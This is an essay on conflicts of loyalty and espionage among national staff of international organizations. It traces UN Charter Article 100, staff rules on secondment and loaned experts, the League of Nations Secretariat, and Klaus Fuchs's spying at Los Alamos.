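# Loyalty and espionage among national staff in international organizations

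## What an international official owes, and to whom

International organizations draw their staff from their member states. An international civil servant works for such an organization and owes official duties to it alone, whatever his or her nationality. Nearly every government has promised by treaty to respect this, but some have used their nationals to spy on the organizations, or on other states from inside them. The problem is older than the United Nations (UN), and it would arise again in any laboratory where several states built advanced artificial intelligence together, because its staff would carry valuable knowledge home.

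The conflict can seem ordinary to the person facing it. Suppose a ministry lends a scientist to an international agency for two years and keeps paying his salary. Near the end of the loan, a senior ministry official who will decide his next post asks him over lunch what he saw at work. Nobody threatens him or offers him money, and he could sincerely regard the conversation as a report to his employer. Whether he may answer depends on what he promised and what his government promised.

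### The Charter and the declaration of office

Both promises go back to Article 100 of the Charter of the United Nations, whose drafters could learn from the League of Nations. Under the article's first paragraph, staff performing their duties "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government or from any other authority" outside the organization, and they must avoid any action that might reflect on their position as officials "responsible only to the Organization". In the second paragraph, each member state undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities".

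The rule needs to bind both staff and states. If it bound only staff, each official would have to resist pressure from his own government, which can usually outlast him. Binding only states would not address an official who asks his government for guidance on his own initiative.

Both paragraphs are about influence over the work, and neither mentions information. A ministry that asks a departing scientist what he saw has arguably not instructed him to do anything in his job, and with his duties nearly over, it is hard to call the question an attempt to influence how he carries them out. For ordinary staff, the rule that covers the lunch is in the lower-ranking Staff Regulations, which the United Nations (2016) issued with an official commentary in *Status, basic rights and duties of United Nations staff members*. Under regulation 1.2(i), staff may not give any government unpublished information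 they know through their position, unless their normal duties require it or the Secretary-General authorizes it. The obligation continues after they leave. The one consequence the commentary mentions for a former staff member who ignores it is a note in his file to prevent the organization from hiring him again, which is not much of a deterrent to someone with a ministry post waiting.

Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, and the "paramount consideration" is to secure the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. "Due regard" goes to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. Geographical spread comes second to ability, but it brings nationals of rival states to work together, and an organization that takes it seriously cannot solve its loyalty problem by hiring from a handful of trusted countries. The Staff Regulations define integrity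 as including probity, impartiality, fairness, honesty and truthfulness, qualities that a recruiter will have trouble checking from an application form.

On entry, every staff member signs a declaration of office before the Secretary-General or a representative. The signatory promises to serve only the organization's interests and not to ask for or "accept" instructions about the job from any government. The Charter, which is older, says "receive" instead of "accept". "Accept" is fairer, since officials cannot stop a government from sending them instructions. Secretaries-General have strongly emphasized the independence that the declaration is meant to secure. UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, quotes Dag Hammarskjöld's warning at Oxford in May 1961 that if states and officials compromised this principle, "the price to be paid may well be peace". However, the declaration does not prevent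 someone who intends to break the promise from signing it.

### The current Standards of Conduct

The *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* set out more fully what independence requires. They come from the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which oversees pay and conditions of service across the UN system. The General Assembly approved a revised edition, begun in 2022, with effect from 1 January 2026. *Resolution from the UN General Assembly on the Common System* (Garwe, 2026), a message from the president of a federation of staff associations to its members, reports the approval and the Assembly's request for more guidance on conflicts of interest. The changes listed in *Human Resources questions* (International Training Centre of the ILO, 2025) concern racism, sexual harassment and exploitation, emerging technologies, social media and data protection, but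 not national loyalty.

The ICSC's Standards state that international civil servants "are not, in any sense, representatives of Governments", and this applies equally to staff on secondment or loan. International civil servants need not give up their political views or national perspectives, but they may not act as go-betweens with their own governments unless the head of the organization asks them to. The Standards call loyalty and integrity "essential" for that role.

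The Standards use softer language for governments. Governments "should not" supplement an official's pay before, during or after an assignment, and "it is understood" that they will refrain from undue influence over officials, including those looking for a job with them. That last provision comes very close to covering the scientist's lunch. But the Standards attach no penalty to it, and could hardly do so, since the governments are the organization's members and collectively its owners.

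The confidentiality rule has a gap for the same reason. It does not affect the "established practices" by which secretariats and member states exchange information, which are supposed to give members the fullest part in the organization's life. Member states are entitled to know a good deal, so an official's conversation with a diplomat from home does not in itself look suspicious, and an official who has disclosed too much has a ready explanation.

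### Career staff, secondment and loaned experts

International officials all owe the same duty, but their ties to their governments vary widely, depending on who selects them, who pays them, who can recall them and who employs them afterwards.

| | Career staff | Secondment | Loaned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The Secretary-General | The Secretary-General, with the home state's agreement | The home state nominates and a UN department chooses |
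| Who pays? | The UN | The UN | The home state |
| Who can recall? | No government | The home state can refuse an extension | The home state, on one month's notice |
| Who employs afterwards? | Whoever will hire them | The home state, which has kept a post open | As a rule the home state, and not the UN for six months |

On paper, the rules strictly separate career staff from governments. Regulation 1.2(j) bars them from accepting any remuneration, gift or honour from any government, and the United Nations commentary extends the ban to a housing supplement, even one unrelated to the person's work. The Secretary-General cannot approve exceptions. Staff may not ask a government to intervene in an appointment or promotion, or allow it to do so.

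Secondment is a fixed period of service by someone who keeps a government post and expects to return to it. The UN appoints and pays the person, who keeps pension and promotion rights at home. Under the commentary on outside employment, being on leave from another employer is a conflict of interest even if that employer gives no directions, so the UN, the government and the staff member must settle the terms in a three-way agreement. The agreement discloses the tie, but the person's future career still depends on the government.

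A loaned expert is a specialist whom a government lends while continuing to pay the salary. The UN calls such people "gratis personnel" and governs their use through its instruction *Gratis personnel* (1999). It may accept them only exceptionally, for very specialized work that its own staff cannot do or for urgent new mandates. It must tell all member states what it needs, and the department concerned then chooses from the candidates they propose. The donor pays all costs except official travel. Loaned experts may not normally supervise staff, and under the model agreement they are not UN officials or staff "in any respect". They do sign an undertaking, and the agreement bars them from taking instructions on their work from any government and from telling any government, during or after the loan, anything they have learned that the UN has not made public. A scientist on loan would break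 this rule by discussing unpublished UN work with his ministry over lunch. The ministry, as the other party to the agreement, undertakes to ensure that he follows the rule.

The UN's rules for experts on loan from governments fit oddly with its rules for career staff. A permanent official may not take a rent subsidy from a government because it might look like a conflict of interest, yet a government may pay a loaned expert's whole salary. The UN also shares discipline with the donor government. If a loaned expert commits a serious breach, the Secretary-General can bar him from the building at once, but needs the donor's agreement to end his service before the month's notice is up. The six-month bar on UN employment after a loan is presumably meant to stop governments from using loans to get their people into permanent posts, but it also means that an expert who has fallen out with his ministry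 cannot simply stay on.

Such loans were fairly common in the 1990s. A UN budget record from the 1996–97 General Assembly session gives a total of 442 people on loan, including 112 with UNSCOM, the special commission that oversaw the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The 1999 instruction did not cover UNSCOM's personnel because they came under separate arrangements from 1991.

### Four different breaches

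"Espionage" is a loose word for what these people might do wrong. They could commit any one of four distinct breaches without committing the others.

An official who takes instructions violates Article 100 even if no secret is involved. For example, he might write a report as his capital directs, using only published figures. Passing on confidential documents, or the knowledge in them, is a breach of confidence even if nobody instructed him to do it, and some people volunteer. The scientist at lunch passes on what he knows without handing over any documents. If the ministry had given him a list of things to look out for before he left, he would also have taken an instruction, and that would raise doubts about his whole two years at the agency.

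When an official collects intelligence under the organization's cover, the target is a third party rather than the organization, perhaps the host state where it has its seat or does its work. The organization provides the official with a visa and a plausible reason to be present. Even if it loses no secrets of its own, governments may stop admitting its staff. Neither the Charter articles nor the Standards mention this practice. Because intelligence work for a government is a second job, the nearest specific rule may be the one on outside employment, under which the Secretary-General cannot approve any government function incompatible with an official's status.

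An official can also steer decisions towards his home state's interests without passing on any information, for instance by tilting a procurement or softening an awkward finding. The ICSC warns staff against helping third parties, including member states, in ways that might lead to preferential treatment. It also considers it inappropriate for staff to write speeches or arguments for government delegates without approval from the head of the organization. Steering is probably the hardest of the four to prove. People who grew up in different countries weigh things differently in good faith, and the Standards allow them to. An investigator who finds a biased decision has to show that the bias came from loyalty to a government and not from training, habit or conviction. The usual protections for secrets don't help much here either, since they don't affect how an official votes on a selection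 panel.

### Spying for a member and spying for an outsider

These breaches also differ in who benefits. Member-state espionage is spying on or through an organization for one of its own member states. Outside-state espionage is spying on a joint body for a state that does not belong to it. A member-state spy typically acts out of loyalty to his home state, as when a scientist lets down the organization by telling his ministry what he saw. An outside-state spy typically betrays both his home state and the organization, as when a scientist sells the same knowledge to a state outside the project.

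The difference matters most for vetting, the inquiry into a person's background, ties and conduct before and during access to secrets. A person who passes receives a clearance. An organization that wants its staff vetted will normally have to rely on their home states, which hold the police and security files. The organization is poorly placed to do the vetting itself, and the Standards tell organizations not to intrude on the private lives of their staff. But a home state's investigators want to know whether the person might betray that state, so they look for foreign contacts, debts, and sympathies with a hostile power. These are sensible things to look for against outside-state espionage, and the home state has good reason to look hard because its own secrets are also at stake.

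The same clearance may be worthless against espionage by a member state, because a scientist loyal to that state can pass it honestly. A spotless record of devotion to his home state gives the organization no assurance about what he will tell that state, and might be why the ministry chose him. In the worst case, the government that certifies him will also debrief him.

Financial checks have a similar weakness. The UN requires its senior officials, at director level and above, to file financial statements covering themselves, their spouses and their dependent children. A truthful statement might expose an official paid by a foreign intelligence service. But an official who helps his own government out of conviction may never be paid, and a list of assets does not reveal the prospect of a good post at home.

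Whether an international official is prosecuted for espionage depends partly on which state he spied for. A state has obvious reasons to prosecute a citizen who sells secrets shared within the organization to a rival, but none to prosecute one who passed them to his own government at its request. If another state wants to try him, the organization may first have to lift his immunity.

Member-state espionage usually serves the official's own state, but it also includes spying for another member. An official who does that betrays his home state, and its security clearance has some chance of stopping him. The risk of espionage for outside states depends on an organization's membership. Nearly every state belongs to the UN, so almost anyone who spies on it does so for a member. A military alliance or a joint weapons project has few members and powerful outsiders, so it faces espionage risks from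 both.

A clearance can have some value even against espionage by member states. It can screen out people who are careless or in debt, and a government that wanted the organization's secrets kept could use its files to send people who would keep them. But the organization would then be relying on the home state's good faith, which it cannot vet.

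## The League of Nations Secretariat and the drafting of Article 100

The League of Nations, founded in 1919 by the victors of the First World War, was the first intergovernmental organization to expect its staff to put it ahead of their own governments. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, did not require this. It provided for a Secretary-General and "such secretaries and staff as may be required", but did not say whom they would answer to. The League could easily have followed older bodies such as the International Telegraph Union, which, as Gram-Skjoldager points out in *From the League of Nations to the United Nations*, had relied on nationals of the host country or on officials sent by governments.

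### Hankey's plan and Drummond's

*Internationalism as an Organisational Practice* (Moraes, 2020) uses the League's archives to reconstruct the competing plans for its secretariat. Maurice Hankey, Britain's Cabinet Secretary, submitted the first detailed plan on 31 March 1919, while he was considering an offer to become Secretary-General. He wanted to divide the secretariat by country. Each of the nine states on the Council, the League's smaller governing body, would have had a section of officials seconded from its foreign ministry, led by a Principal Secretary who kept in touch with the government at home. The Secretary-General would have served the nine Principal Secretaries with the help of a deputy and a small clerical staff. Hankey took the design from the Allies' wartime councils, which he had helped to organize.

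His plan would have removed the conflict of loyalties by abandoning international loyalty. A Principal Secretary who told his capital everything he heard in Geneva would have been doing his job. But no government could have told the secretariat anything it wanted to keep from the other eight, and almost nobody there would have worked for the League as a whole.

Hankey turned down the post in April, after the Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, asked him whether he really wanted to leave the Cabinet for "a weak and untried international organ". The job went to Eric Drummond, a Foreign Office official. Others were already moving away from Hankey's design. An American memorandum of 20 May proposed that League officials should have no relation to their own governments, and a member of the British delegation suggested employing some international officials alongside the national representatives.

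Drummond went further in the plan he submitted on 31 May. He divided the secretariat by subject, so that the head of the economic section, for instance, would deal with an economic problem on behalf of all the members. He later said that national sections would have produced "nothing more and nothing less than a permanent conference". But his chart of the new secretariat had a nationality beside almost every senior post: English for economics and finance, Italian for treaties, French or American for publicity.

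### The Balfour and Noblemaire reports

Drummond needed the member states to endorse his reading of the Covenant, and in May 1920 the Council approved a report by its British member, Arthur Balfour. Hammarskjöld (1961), in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, calls the report the classic statement of the principles. Balfour wrote that the Secretary-General had to find the best people for each job but also had to draw them from various nations, because no nation or group of nations should have a monopoly on staffing an international institution. Once appointed, they stopped being servants of their own countries and became, "for the time being", servants only of the League. Their duties were "not national but international". On the same day the Council barred staff from accepting honours or decorations while they served.

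Balfour meant "for the time being" literally. He recommended temporary contracts for senior staff, and most of them came on five-year secondments from their governments. He feared that permanent officials would become a "bureaucratic caste" with no connection to the life of any country, and Drummond shared this worry. However, as Moraes recounts, governments could offer promotion to people on such contracts or threaten them with demotion or dismissal. Drummond was technically on secondment from the British government throughout his fourteen years in the job.

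The Noblemaire report of 1921, the first thorough study of League staffing, kept Balfour's principle but disagreed with him about contracts. It called some job security "indispensable" for the daily work and recommended a mixture of long and short contracts, along with staff regulations. The League was slow to follow the report's advice on security. It created a compulsory pension fund in 1923 and an employment tribunal in 1927, but did not introduce permanent contracts in the form reformers wanted until October 1932.

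Under the first edition of the League's staff regulations, in 1922, officials were responsible to the Secretary-General alone and could not "seek or receive instructions from any other authority". They needed his consent to hold political office or take a second job, and had to keep confidential matters strictly secret. Balfour's phrase also became a staff rule. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Between internationalism and integrity* quotes it from the 1926 edition, next to an almost identical sentence from the UN's 2018 regulations.

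Drummond also had to defend his control of appointments. At the first meeting of the Assembly, South Africa proposed that two Council members join him in approving new staff. He instead offered a selection committee inside the Secretariat, without any Council members, and the Assembly accepted. This mattered for loyalty because it gave governments no formal role in choosing the League's staff. *The Construction of the League of Nations Secretariat* (Gram-Skjoldager and Ikonomou, 2019) traces core traits of the League's identity and capacity to the recruitment habits it formed between 1919 and 1923.

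### Who held the senior posts

Governments could place their nationals in the Secretariat without a formal claim to a post. Drummond quietly earmarked most of the important posts for nationals of the major states. He expected these officials to stay in continuous contact with their governments but strongly discouraged junior officials from doing so. Officials from the same country tended to cluster in particular offices, and Drummond's closest assistants were British or came from the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire. The staff became more varied at lower levels, and Gram-Skjoldager counts 15 nationalities in 1920 and 43 in 1938.

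In 1925 William Rappard, who headed the section that supervised the League's mandated territories, wrote in a book that the chief British, French and Italian officials had the task of making their governments' views prevail. Drummond objected at a directors' meeting. He said these officials had to keep in close touch with their governments, which had great influence in international politics, but did not try to make their governments' views prevail, and should not. Like Article 100 later, his position left open how much officials could tell their foreign ministries.

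Drummond did much of his diplomacy in private talks, and the Council often met secretly in his office, but he briefed the heads of section on his current business at their weekly meetings. Junior officials also saw many papers. The Registry, which received incoming mail, sent each matter to a junior official in the relevant section, who passed it up only if he could not settle it. This was efficient, but it must have made it difficult to keep a document from officials of any particular nationality.

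When Germany joined the League in 1926, its foreign ministry treated Secretariat jobs as a national gain. According to the historian Marshall Lee, an anonymous official in Berlin had estimated in the winter of 1923–24 that Germany could expect between 41 and 59 positions. Drummond got the demand down to ten. Lee's description of "nationalistic knots within the international fabric" of the Secretariat fits the British and French offices as well as the German one.

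### Reports to Rome and Berlin

From 1927 Benito Mussolini's government required Italians to get its permission before they joined the League's staff. This vetting presumably favoured candidates whose first loyalty was to the regime. Soon openly fascist officials were working against the Secretariat's independence. Gram-Skjoldager reports that in the late 1920s and early 1930s German and Italian staff took directions from their foreign ministries and leaked information to Berlin and Rome. She doesn't name the officials or describe what they leaked, so it is hard to judge the damage.

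Drummond's response was mild. In June 1928, after some Italian officials had made an aggressive political display in Geneva, he sent the heads of section a circular reminding them that staff had equal duties to all members and could not favor their own government. The League needed Italy's membership more than Italy did, which made Italian staff hard to discipline. Drummond was reluctant to reprimand them publicly or to stop employing them because Italy might have left the League and he could not be sure that Britain and France would support him.

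### The Committee of Thirteen

In 1929 the Assembly appointed a committee of thirteen to examine how the League ran its staff, and the committee split the following year. The majority wanted officials to "remain strictly international in character" and recommended permanent contracts. The minority, led by Germany and Italy, rejected the idea of an international official. They argued that the Secretariat's principal officers had enormous political influence, so it was a mistake to treat them as neutral administrators. They also argued that there could be no "international man" because there was no world state. In their view, an international spirit could only come from people who openly represented opinion in their own countries and worked together. The minority therefore proposed that the Secretary-General chair a board of government representatives.

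This was close to Hankey's plan. In July 1930, the Spectator's *The League Secretariat* described the minority report as an attempt to destroy the principle of an international civil service by bringing in national delegates on secondment. Italy also attacked permanent posts. According to an August 1930 press report headlined *LEAGUE OF NATIONS*, the Italian government complained of "Anglo-French hegemony" and argued that good officials need not worry about having their contracts renewed, while a mediocre one with a permanent post could never be removed.

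The minority's description of the top of the Secretariat was fairly accurate. The Secretary-General was British, his deputy was French, and the great powers held most of the important posts by custom. The majority answered that Britain and France had not used these posts to influence the Secretariat. That is hard to check, because governments whose nationals already run an office may have little need to press them. The majority also argued that any state could at least expect impartial treatment from the Secretariat. Its claim that a board of national representatives would end in deadlock seems right. The minority's remedy would also have suited the two governments whose officials were already reporting home, because it would have made that reporting legitimate.

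Supporters of an international service did not have to believe that officials could shed their nationality. In 1932 Harold Butler, a senior figure at the International Labour Organization, wrote that an international staff should consist of people with thoroughly national educations, and that "colourless cosmopolitans" would lack the variety of experience the work required. In its argument about the "international man", the minority confused having a national outlook with taking orders from a national government.

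The smaller member states also preferred Drummond's system, which gave them more standing than a board that the great powers would have dominated. The Assembly could not agree on many of the committee's recommendations, but it rejected the German and Italian proposal almost unanimously.

In 1932 the League added a declaration of loyalty, in which new officials promised to carry out their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience" and otherwise gave much the same undertakings as UN staff do now. Italy disliked the declaration, which contradicted Italian legislation. Some Americans worked for the Secretariat although the United States was not a member, and the State Department satisfied itself that the declaration was not an oath of allegiance. Egon Ranshofen-Wertheimer, who spent ten years on the staff, later commented that conscientious officials did not need the declaration and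 that it would not stop a national agent.

### Avenol in 1940

Joseph Avenol, a French economist who had been Drummond's deputy, made a version of this declaration in December 1932 and became Secretary-General the following July. In the late 1930s he cut the staff because the League was short of money, but he also used the cuts to remove officials whose politics he disliked, including Marcel Hoden, his own chief of staff. Hoden had criticized the Munich agreement of 1938, under which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. That year an American diplomat reported that Britain and France were pressing Avenol to "purge" left-wingers and outspoken critics of their policy towards the dictatorships. If the diplomat was right, the League's two main supporters were also interfering with its staff.

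After France fell in June 1940, Avenol became convinced that Germany would win the war. He told colleagues that the League should work with the Germans to drive the British out of Europe. In July he tried to reach the German consul through Thanassis Aghnides, a Greek official, who refused to help. He also wrote to the new French government at Vichy to pledge his support. Vichy did not want a Frenchman in charge of the League and told him to resign, and on 25 July he announced that he would. He then tried to close the League, arguing that it had no budget, but its Supervisory Commission and the Council rejected the plan. He left at the end of August, and his Irish deputy, Sean Lester, took over.

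Much of this story comes from the diary of Lester, Avenol's main opponent in the Secretariat. Avenol denied the worst charge, that he had gone to Bern to offer the League to Germany and Italy, and the political scientist Arthur Rovine found no definitive proof of it in 1970. But Avenol's general sympathies are not in much doubt. He told an American colleague in a letter of 1 September that the German and Italian programmes "should not be rejected wholesale".

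The nature of Avenol's disloyalty is more disputed. Rovine and James Barros, another scholar of the League's secretaries-general, saw him as a French nationalist in the wrong job, while Avenol called himself an apolitical technocrat. Moraes rejects both descriptions and argues that he was a fascist internationalist who wanted a European organization that could work with the Axis. On any of these readings, Avenol sought out governments to serve, and the clearest instruction he received from one was to resign, so a rule against taking instructions would hardly have covered his conduct.

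Lester, Aghnides and the few other senior officials who remained would not go along with Avenol. He offered Lester unlimited leave on full pay if he went home to Ireland, but Lester stayed. When Avenol speculated about what Hitler and Mussolini would want from the League, Lester told him that this had nothing to do with the Secretariat's duty. The dispute was one of the best tests of international loyalty in the League's history, because Lester, an Irishman, and Aghnides, a Greek, were defending the organization against its own head without orders from anyone.

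### Whether the ideal failed

Historians disagree about how much Drummond achieved. Moraes considers his office independent and innovative, and quotes Susan Pedersen's judgment that nothing the League produced was "more quietly revolutionary" than its Secretariat. Burley (2019), in *The independence of the international civil service, 1919-2019*, credits Drummond with building the first independent service of its kind. Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, is much less impressed, finding that despite Drummond's efforts, independence under the League remained "a nascent concept", ambiguous and poorly understood. Moraes and Tavadian differ partly because Moraes looks mainly at what the officials accomplished, while Tavadian looks mainly at the protections they had.

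Defenders of the League often argue that its civil service worked until member states turned against the organization, and this is mostly true of the staff as a whole. The leaks to Rome and Berlin came from nationals of Italy and Germany, which were publicly attacking the Secretariat's independence, and Drummond's basic structure lasted as long as the League did. However, the good record of the early 1920s is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments largely left the Secretariat alone in those years and may have seen little there worth subverting.

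The defence is too favourable to the top of the organization. The great powers held senior posts from the beginning, with Drummond's agreement, and he expected the people in them to stay close to their governments. The League never asked its high officials to do without national ties, so its record doesn't show whether they could have. Promises by the staff proved to be little protection once a determined government wanted them broken.

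### San Francisco and the Preparatory Commission

An Italian official who took orders from Rome broke the League's staff regulations, but the Italian government broke no corresponding rule by giving them because, as Tavadian notes, only those regulations protected the independence of the staff. The Covenant granted officials diplomatic privileges while on League business, but the detailed agreement of 1926 was with Switzerland and did not bind the other members. During the Second World War, France and Spain did not always respect the status of League officials trying to leave Europe.

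China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly proposed what became Article 100 of the UN Charter, and the San Francisco conference accepted it unanimously in 1945. The article took its ban on staff seeking or receiving instructions almost word for word from the League's regulations. It added an undertaking by member states not to influence the staff. Both Hammarskjöld and Gram-Skjoldager trace this addition to the conduct of the Germans and Italians. Under the Charter, a government that instructed its nationals in the Secretariat would be breaking a treaty. The Charter also provided for immunities, which a separate convention spelled out in 1946.

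The Charter's drafters evidently thought the League's experiment had been worth repeating. Hammarskjöld said it had shown that a service responsible only to the organization was "workable and efficient". He was speaking in 1961, while defending that ideal against Soviet attacks, so he had reason to present the League's record favorably. But the drafters' decision to move the rule from a staff handbook into the Charter supports his assessment.

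The Preparatory Commission, which met in London to set up the new organization, then had to decide whether the UN should need a government's consent to appoint one of its nationals. The International Institute of Agriculture, founded in 1905, had set a precedent by hiring staff only with their governments' prior approval. Hammarskjöld does not name the state that proposed requiring consent, but he reports its argument that the Secretariat could not work without the confidence of governments, and that governments would have more confidence in people they had approved. The state also argued that these officials would be exclusively international once appointed.

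The great majority of members rejected this proposal. They did not want the regulations to give governments any particular rights over appointments, which could be used to put political pressure on the Secretary-General. Mussolini's rule of 1927 had shown that a regime could use a consent requirement to keep out any national it considered disloyal, and that those it approved would know they owed it their posts. The proposal still had some merit, because a government that distrusts the people in a secretariat will tell it less, and the home state usually knows most about a candidate's past. The Commission gave up the help that governments might have provided in checking candidates so that they would not have a veto over the staff.

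## Klaus Fuchs and the British Mission at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a joint project of wartime allies, not an international organization. The United States ran it, Britain and Canada took part by agreement, and the staff owed no duty to any body above the three governments. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union, an ally that was not part of the project, so this was espionage for an outside state. The Americans had also let the British government decide which of its people could be trusted, the opposite of the choice the UN's founders made soon afterwards.

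### How the British joined

Britain took the bomb seriously before the United States did. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, predicted that a fairly small mass of uranium-235 would support an explosive chain reaction. But Britain's project, codenamed Tube Alloys, lacked the steel and skilled labour to build even a pilot plant. In 1942 the US Army took over the American work under General Leslie Groves. According to *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983), the Army's security rules soon cut the exchange of information with Britain to little more than gaseous diffusion (a method of enriching uranium) and the use of heavy water in reactors.

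Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored the exchange with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each country promised not to tell third parties anything about the work without the other's consent. Scientists in the two countries working on the same section of the research would share information fully. A joint committee would approve, case by case, arrangements for sharing information about the large plants that would make the bomb's fuel. What Britain learned therefore depended a good deal on where its scientists worked.

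Britain gave up on a wartime atomic bomb project at home and sent its scientists to America. Nineteen of them eventually worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. They joined existing groups, and six came to lead joint groups. Several were refugees from Germany, Austria and Poland. Britain paid Fuchs's salary throughout, so he was in effect an expert on loan.

### Clearance by assurance

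Groves did not have the British scientists vetted. According to a 1950 summary of the case by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), he accepted the British Supply Mission's assurance that British security had cleared every member before departure. In April 1943 the FBI had agreed not to investigate anyone connected with the bomb project unless military intelligence asked, and the Army never asked it to investigate any of the British scientists. The FBI learned Fuchs's name in March 1944 only because it had inquired who they were.

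The United States continued to accept British clearances after the war. When Fuchs returned for a conference in November 1947, a British official wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the Manhattan Project's civilian successor, to request clearance for him. The Commission granted it sixteen days later without asking the FBI to check his name. When asked about its policy in February 1950, the Commission said that it accepted British and Canadian clearances "just as they accept ours". This reciprocity, later also a feature of NATO's system of national clearances, made it awkward for one ally to start checking another's people.

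A check in 1947 might have found an entry for Fuchs in German security police lists that the FBI already held. The police had drawn up the lists in 1941, before the invasion of the Soviet Union, and the FBI's representative in London had sent them home in June 1945. The entry gave Fuchs's name, birthplace and date of birth, but the FBI did not connect it with the British physicist until 1949, when it had other reasons to look at him.

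### What British security knew

Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain in 1933. The following year, the German consul in Bristol told the local chief constable about Fuchs's party work. *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003), a BBC report on newly released files from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, found no evidence that anyone had examined the claim. British officials thought it biased because it came from the Gestapo. They had good reason to distrust what the Gestapo said about its enemies, but this claim was true.

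When war broke out, Britain exempted Fuchs from the restrictions on enemy aliens because he was a refugee from the Nazis, but in 1940 it interned him and sent him to Canada. The University of Edinburgh, where he had been doing research, got him released, and he was back in Britain by January 1941.

Peierls then asked for Fuchs. In a recollection quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, Peierls says that there was some difficulty over clearance and that he was told not to explain the work to Fuchs. He replied that a theorist would be useless unless he knew exactly what the project was trying to do, and that there was "no half-way house". Fuchs started in May 1941. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, by a self-published researcher, cites a letter in which Peierls admitted having to wait for the clearance, and argues that the process continued for months after Fuchs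 had started.

MI5's inquiry in 1941 consisted largely of asking the chief constable of Birmingham whether Fuchs had attracted attention for his politics. The chief constable replied that Fuchs had not, and that Peierls had vouched for him. The main character reference therefore came from Peierls, who most wanted to hire Fuchs, and the rest came from Fuchs himself, who said that he took only a "passive" interest in politics. Fuchs told the FBI in 1950 that he had sent leaflets from Scotland to Germany for the German Communist Party and had belonged to its underground section in Britain. An investigator who questioned other German refugees might have found this out.

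Fuchs was already a spy when he became a British citizen in August 1942. His employers had recommended him, and the Birmingham police had again reported no political activity.

MI5 had more doubts in 1943. An informant had told one of its officers, Daphne Bosanquet, that Fuchs took part in the usual propaganda but was never prominent in it. After a two-week check on his mail, she concluded that he was unlikely to be in touch with anyone of interest and could safely stay in his job. A colleague, A. d'Arcy Hughes, objected that a man like Fuchs would probably cause no trouble at work but might well be passing on information. MI5 still cleared him for America. A Major Garrett reasoned that he would be "rather safer" there because he would find it hard to meet communists. In 1944, when Fuchs was already in the United States, Garrett wrote that it did not seem desirable to mention his "proclivities"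 to the American authorities. The assurance Groves had received, that British security had cleared Fuchs, was accurate but left out the arguments inside MI5.

The warnings continued after Fuchs came home in 1946 to work at Harwell, Britain's new atomic research establishment. Michael Serpell of MI5 pointed out that Fuchs's quiet behaviour did nothing to reduce the danger, but another officer, Roger Hollis, saw no sign that he was likely to be a spy. Henry Arnold, Harwell's security officer, also passed on concerns. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947 but found nothing, and he kept his job. According to *What did you do to them Klaus?* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), the surveillance failed because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. Martin Deutsch, a physicist who had known Fuchs at Los Alamos, later told the FBI that someone at a cocktail party at Peierls's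 home at Christmas 1948 had remarked that Fuchs had once been a communist and that British security was looking into it.

British investigators repeatedly asked whether Fuchs was politically active in Britain, but a competent spy has good reason to avoid political activity. The same question would have been no more useful at Los Alamos. Deutsch recalled that nearly every scientist there discussed whether the Russians should know about the bomb, and that Fuchs was the only one he knew who stayed out of these discussions.

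Britain had its own secrets to protect, but it was at war and short of theorists. Kassimeris and Price note that it cleared a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs whom it would have turned down in peacetime. The Soviet Union was an ally from June 1941, which must have made such beliefs seem less dangerous. Once Fuchs had become valuable, officials also weighed each new doubt against his good record at work.

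### What he passed, and to whom

Fuchs volunteered as a spy by approaching Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German communist, who put him in touch with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. A Soviet file dates his first contact to August 1941, while MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* puts it late that year, after the German invasion of the Soviet Union. He later said he believed that the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb.

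| Period | Place of work | Soviet contact | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–42 | Birmingham | A GRU contact, reached through Kuczynski | Tube Alloys research |
| 1942–43 | Birmingham | Ursula Beurton, "Sonya", at meetings in Banbury | Tube Alloys documents |
| 1944 | New York | Harry Gold, an American courier he knew as "Raymond" | Reports on gaseous diffusion |
| 1945 | Los Alamos | Gold, in Santa Fe | Design of the plutonium bomb |
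| 1946–49 | Harwell | Soviet contacts in Britain, with a break | More of what he had learned in America |

The most valuable information Fuchs gave the Soviet Union was the design of the plutonium bomb. The bomb works by implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. The Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore and could produce plutonium more easily than enough uranium-235 for a simpler weapon. Its first bomb, tested in 1949, copied the American implosion design.

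### Compartments and the laboratory fence

Groves relied heavily on compartmentalization, under which each person learned only what their task required. At the plants that made the bomb's fuel, most workers did not know what the product was for.

At Los Alamos, by contrast, the scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss the work freely among themselves, and they held a regular colloquium where groups reported their problems to each other. In return, the Army kept the laboratory remote, fenced it, censored the mail and restricted travel. To make implosion work, specialists in explosives, fluid dynamics, metallurgy and nuclear physics had to adjust their designs to each other's results, and rigid compartments would have slowed them down. Peierls's remark about the half-way house applied to most of these specialists, especially the theorists.

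Fuchs worked in the Theoretical Physics Division under the German-born American physicist Hans Bethe, a position that gave him an excellent view of the whole project. When the FBI interviewed his former colleagues, Bethe said that Fuchs knew as much restricted information as anyone and hardly needed to ask questions. Victor Weisskopf, another theorist, said Fuchs had been in a position to know everything at Los Alamos. Both men were shocked and may have exaggerated, but the division's calculations did contribute to most parts of the bomb.

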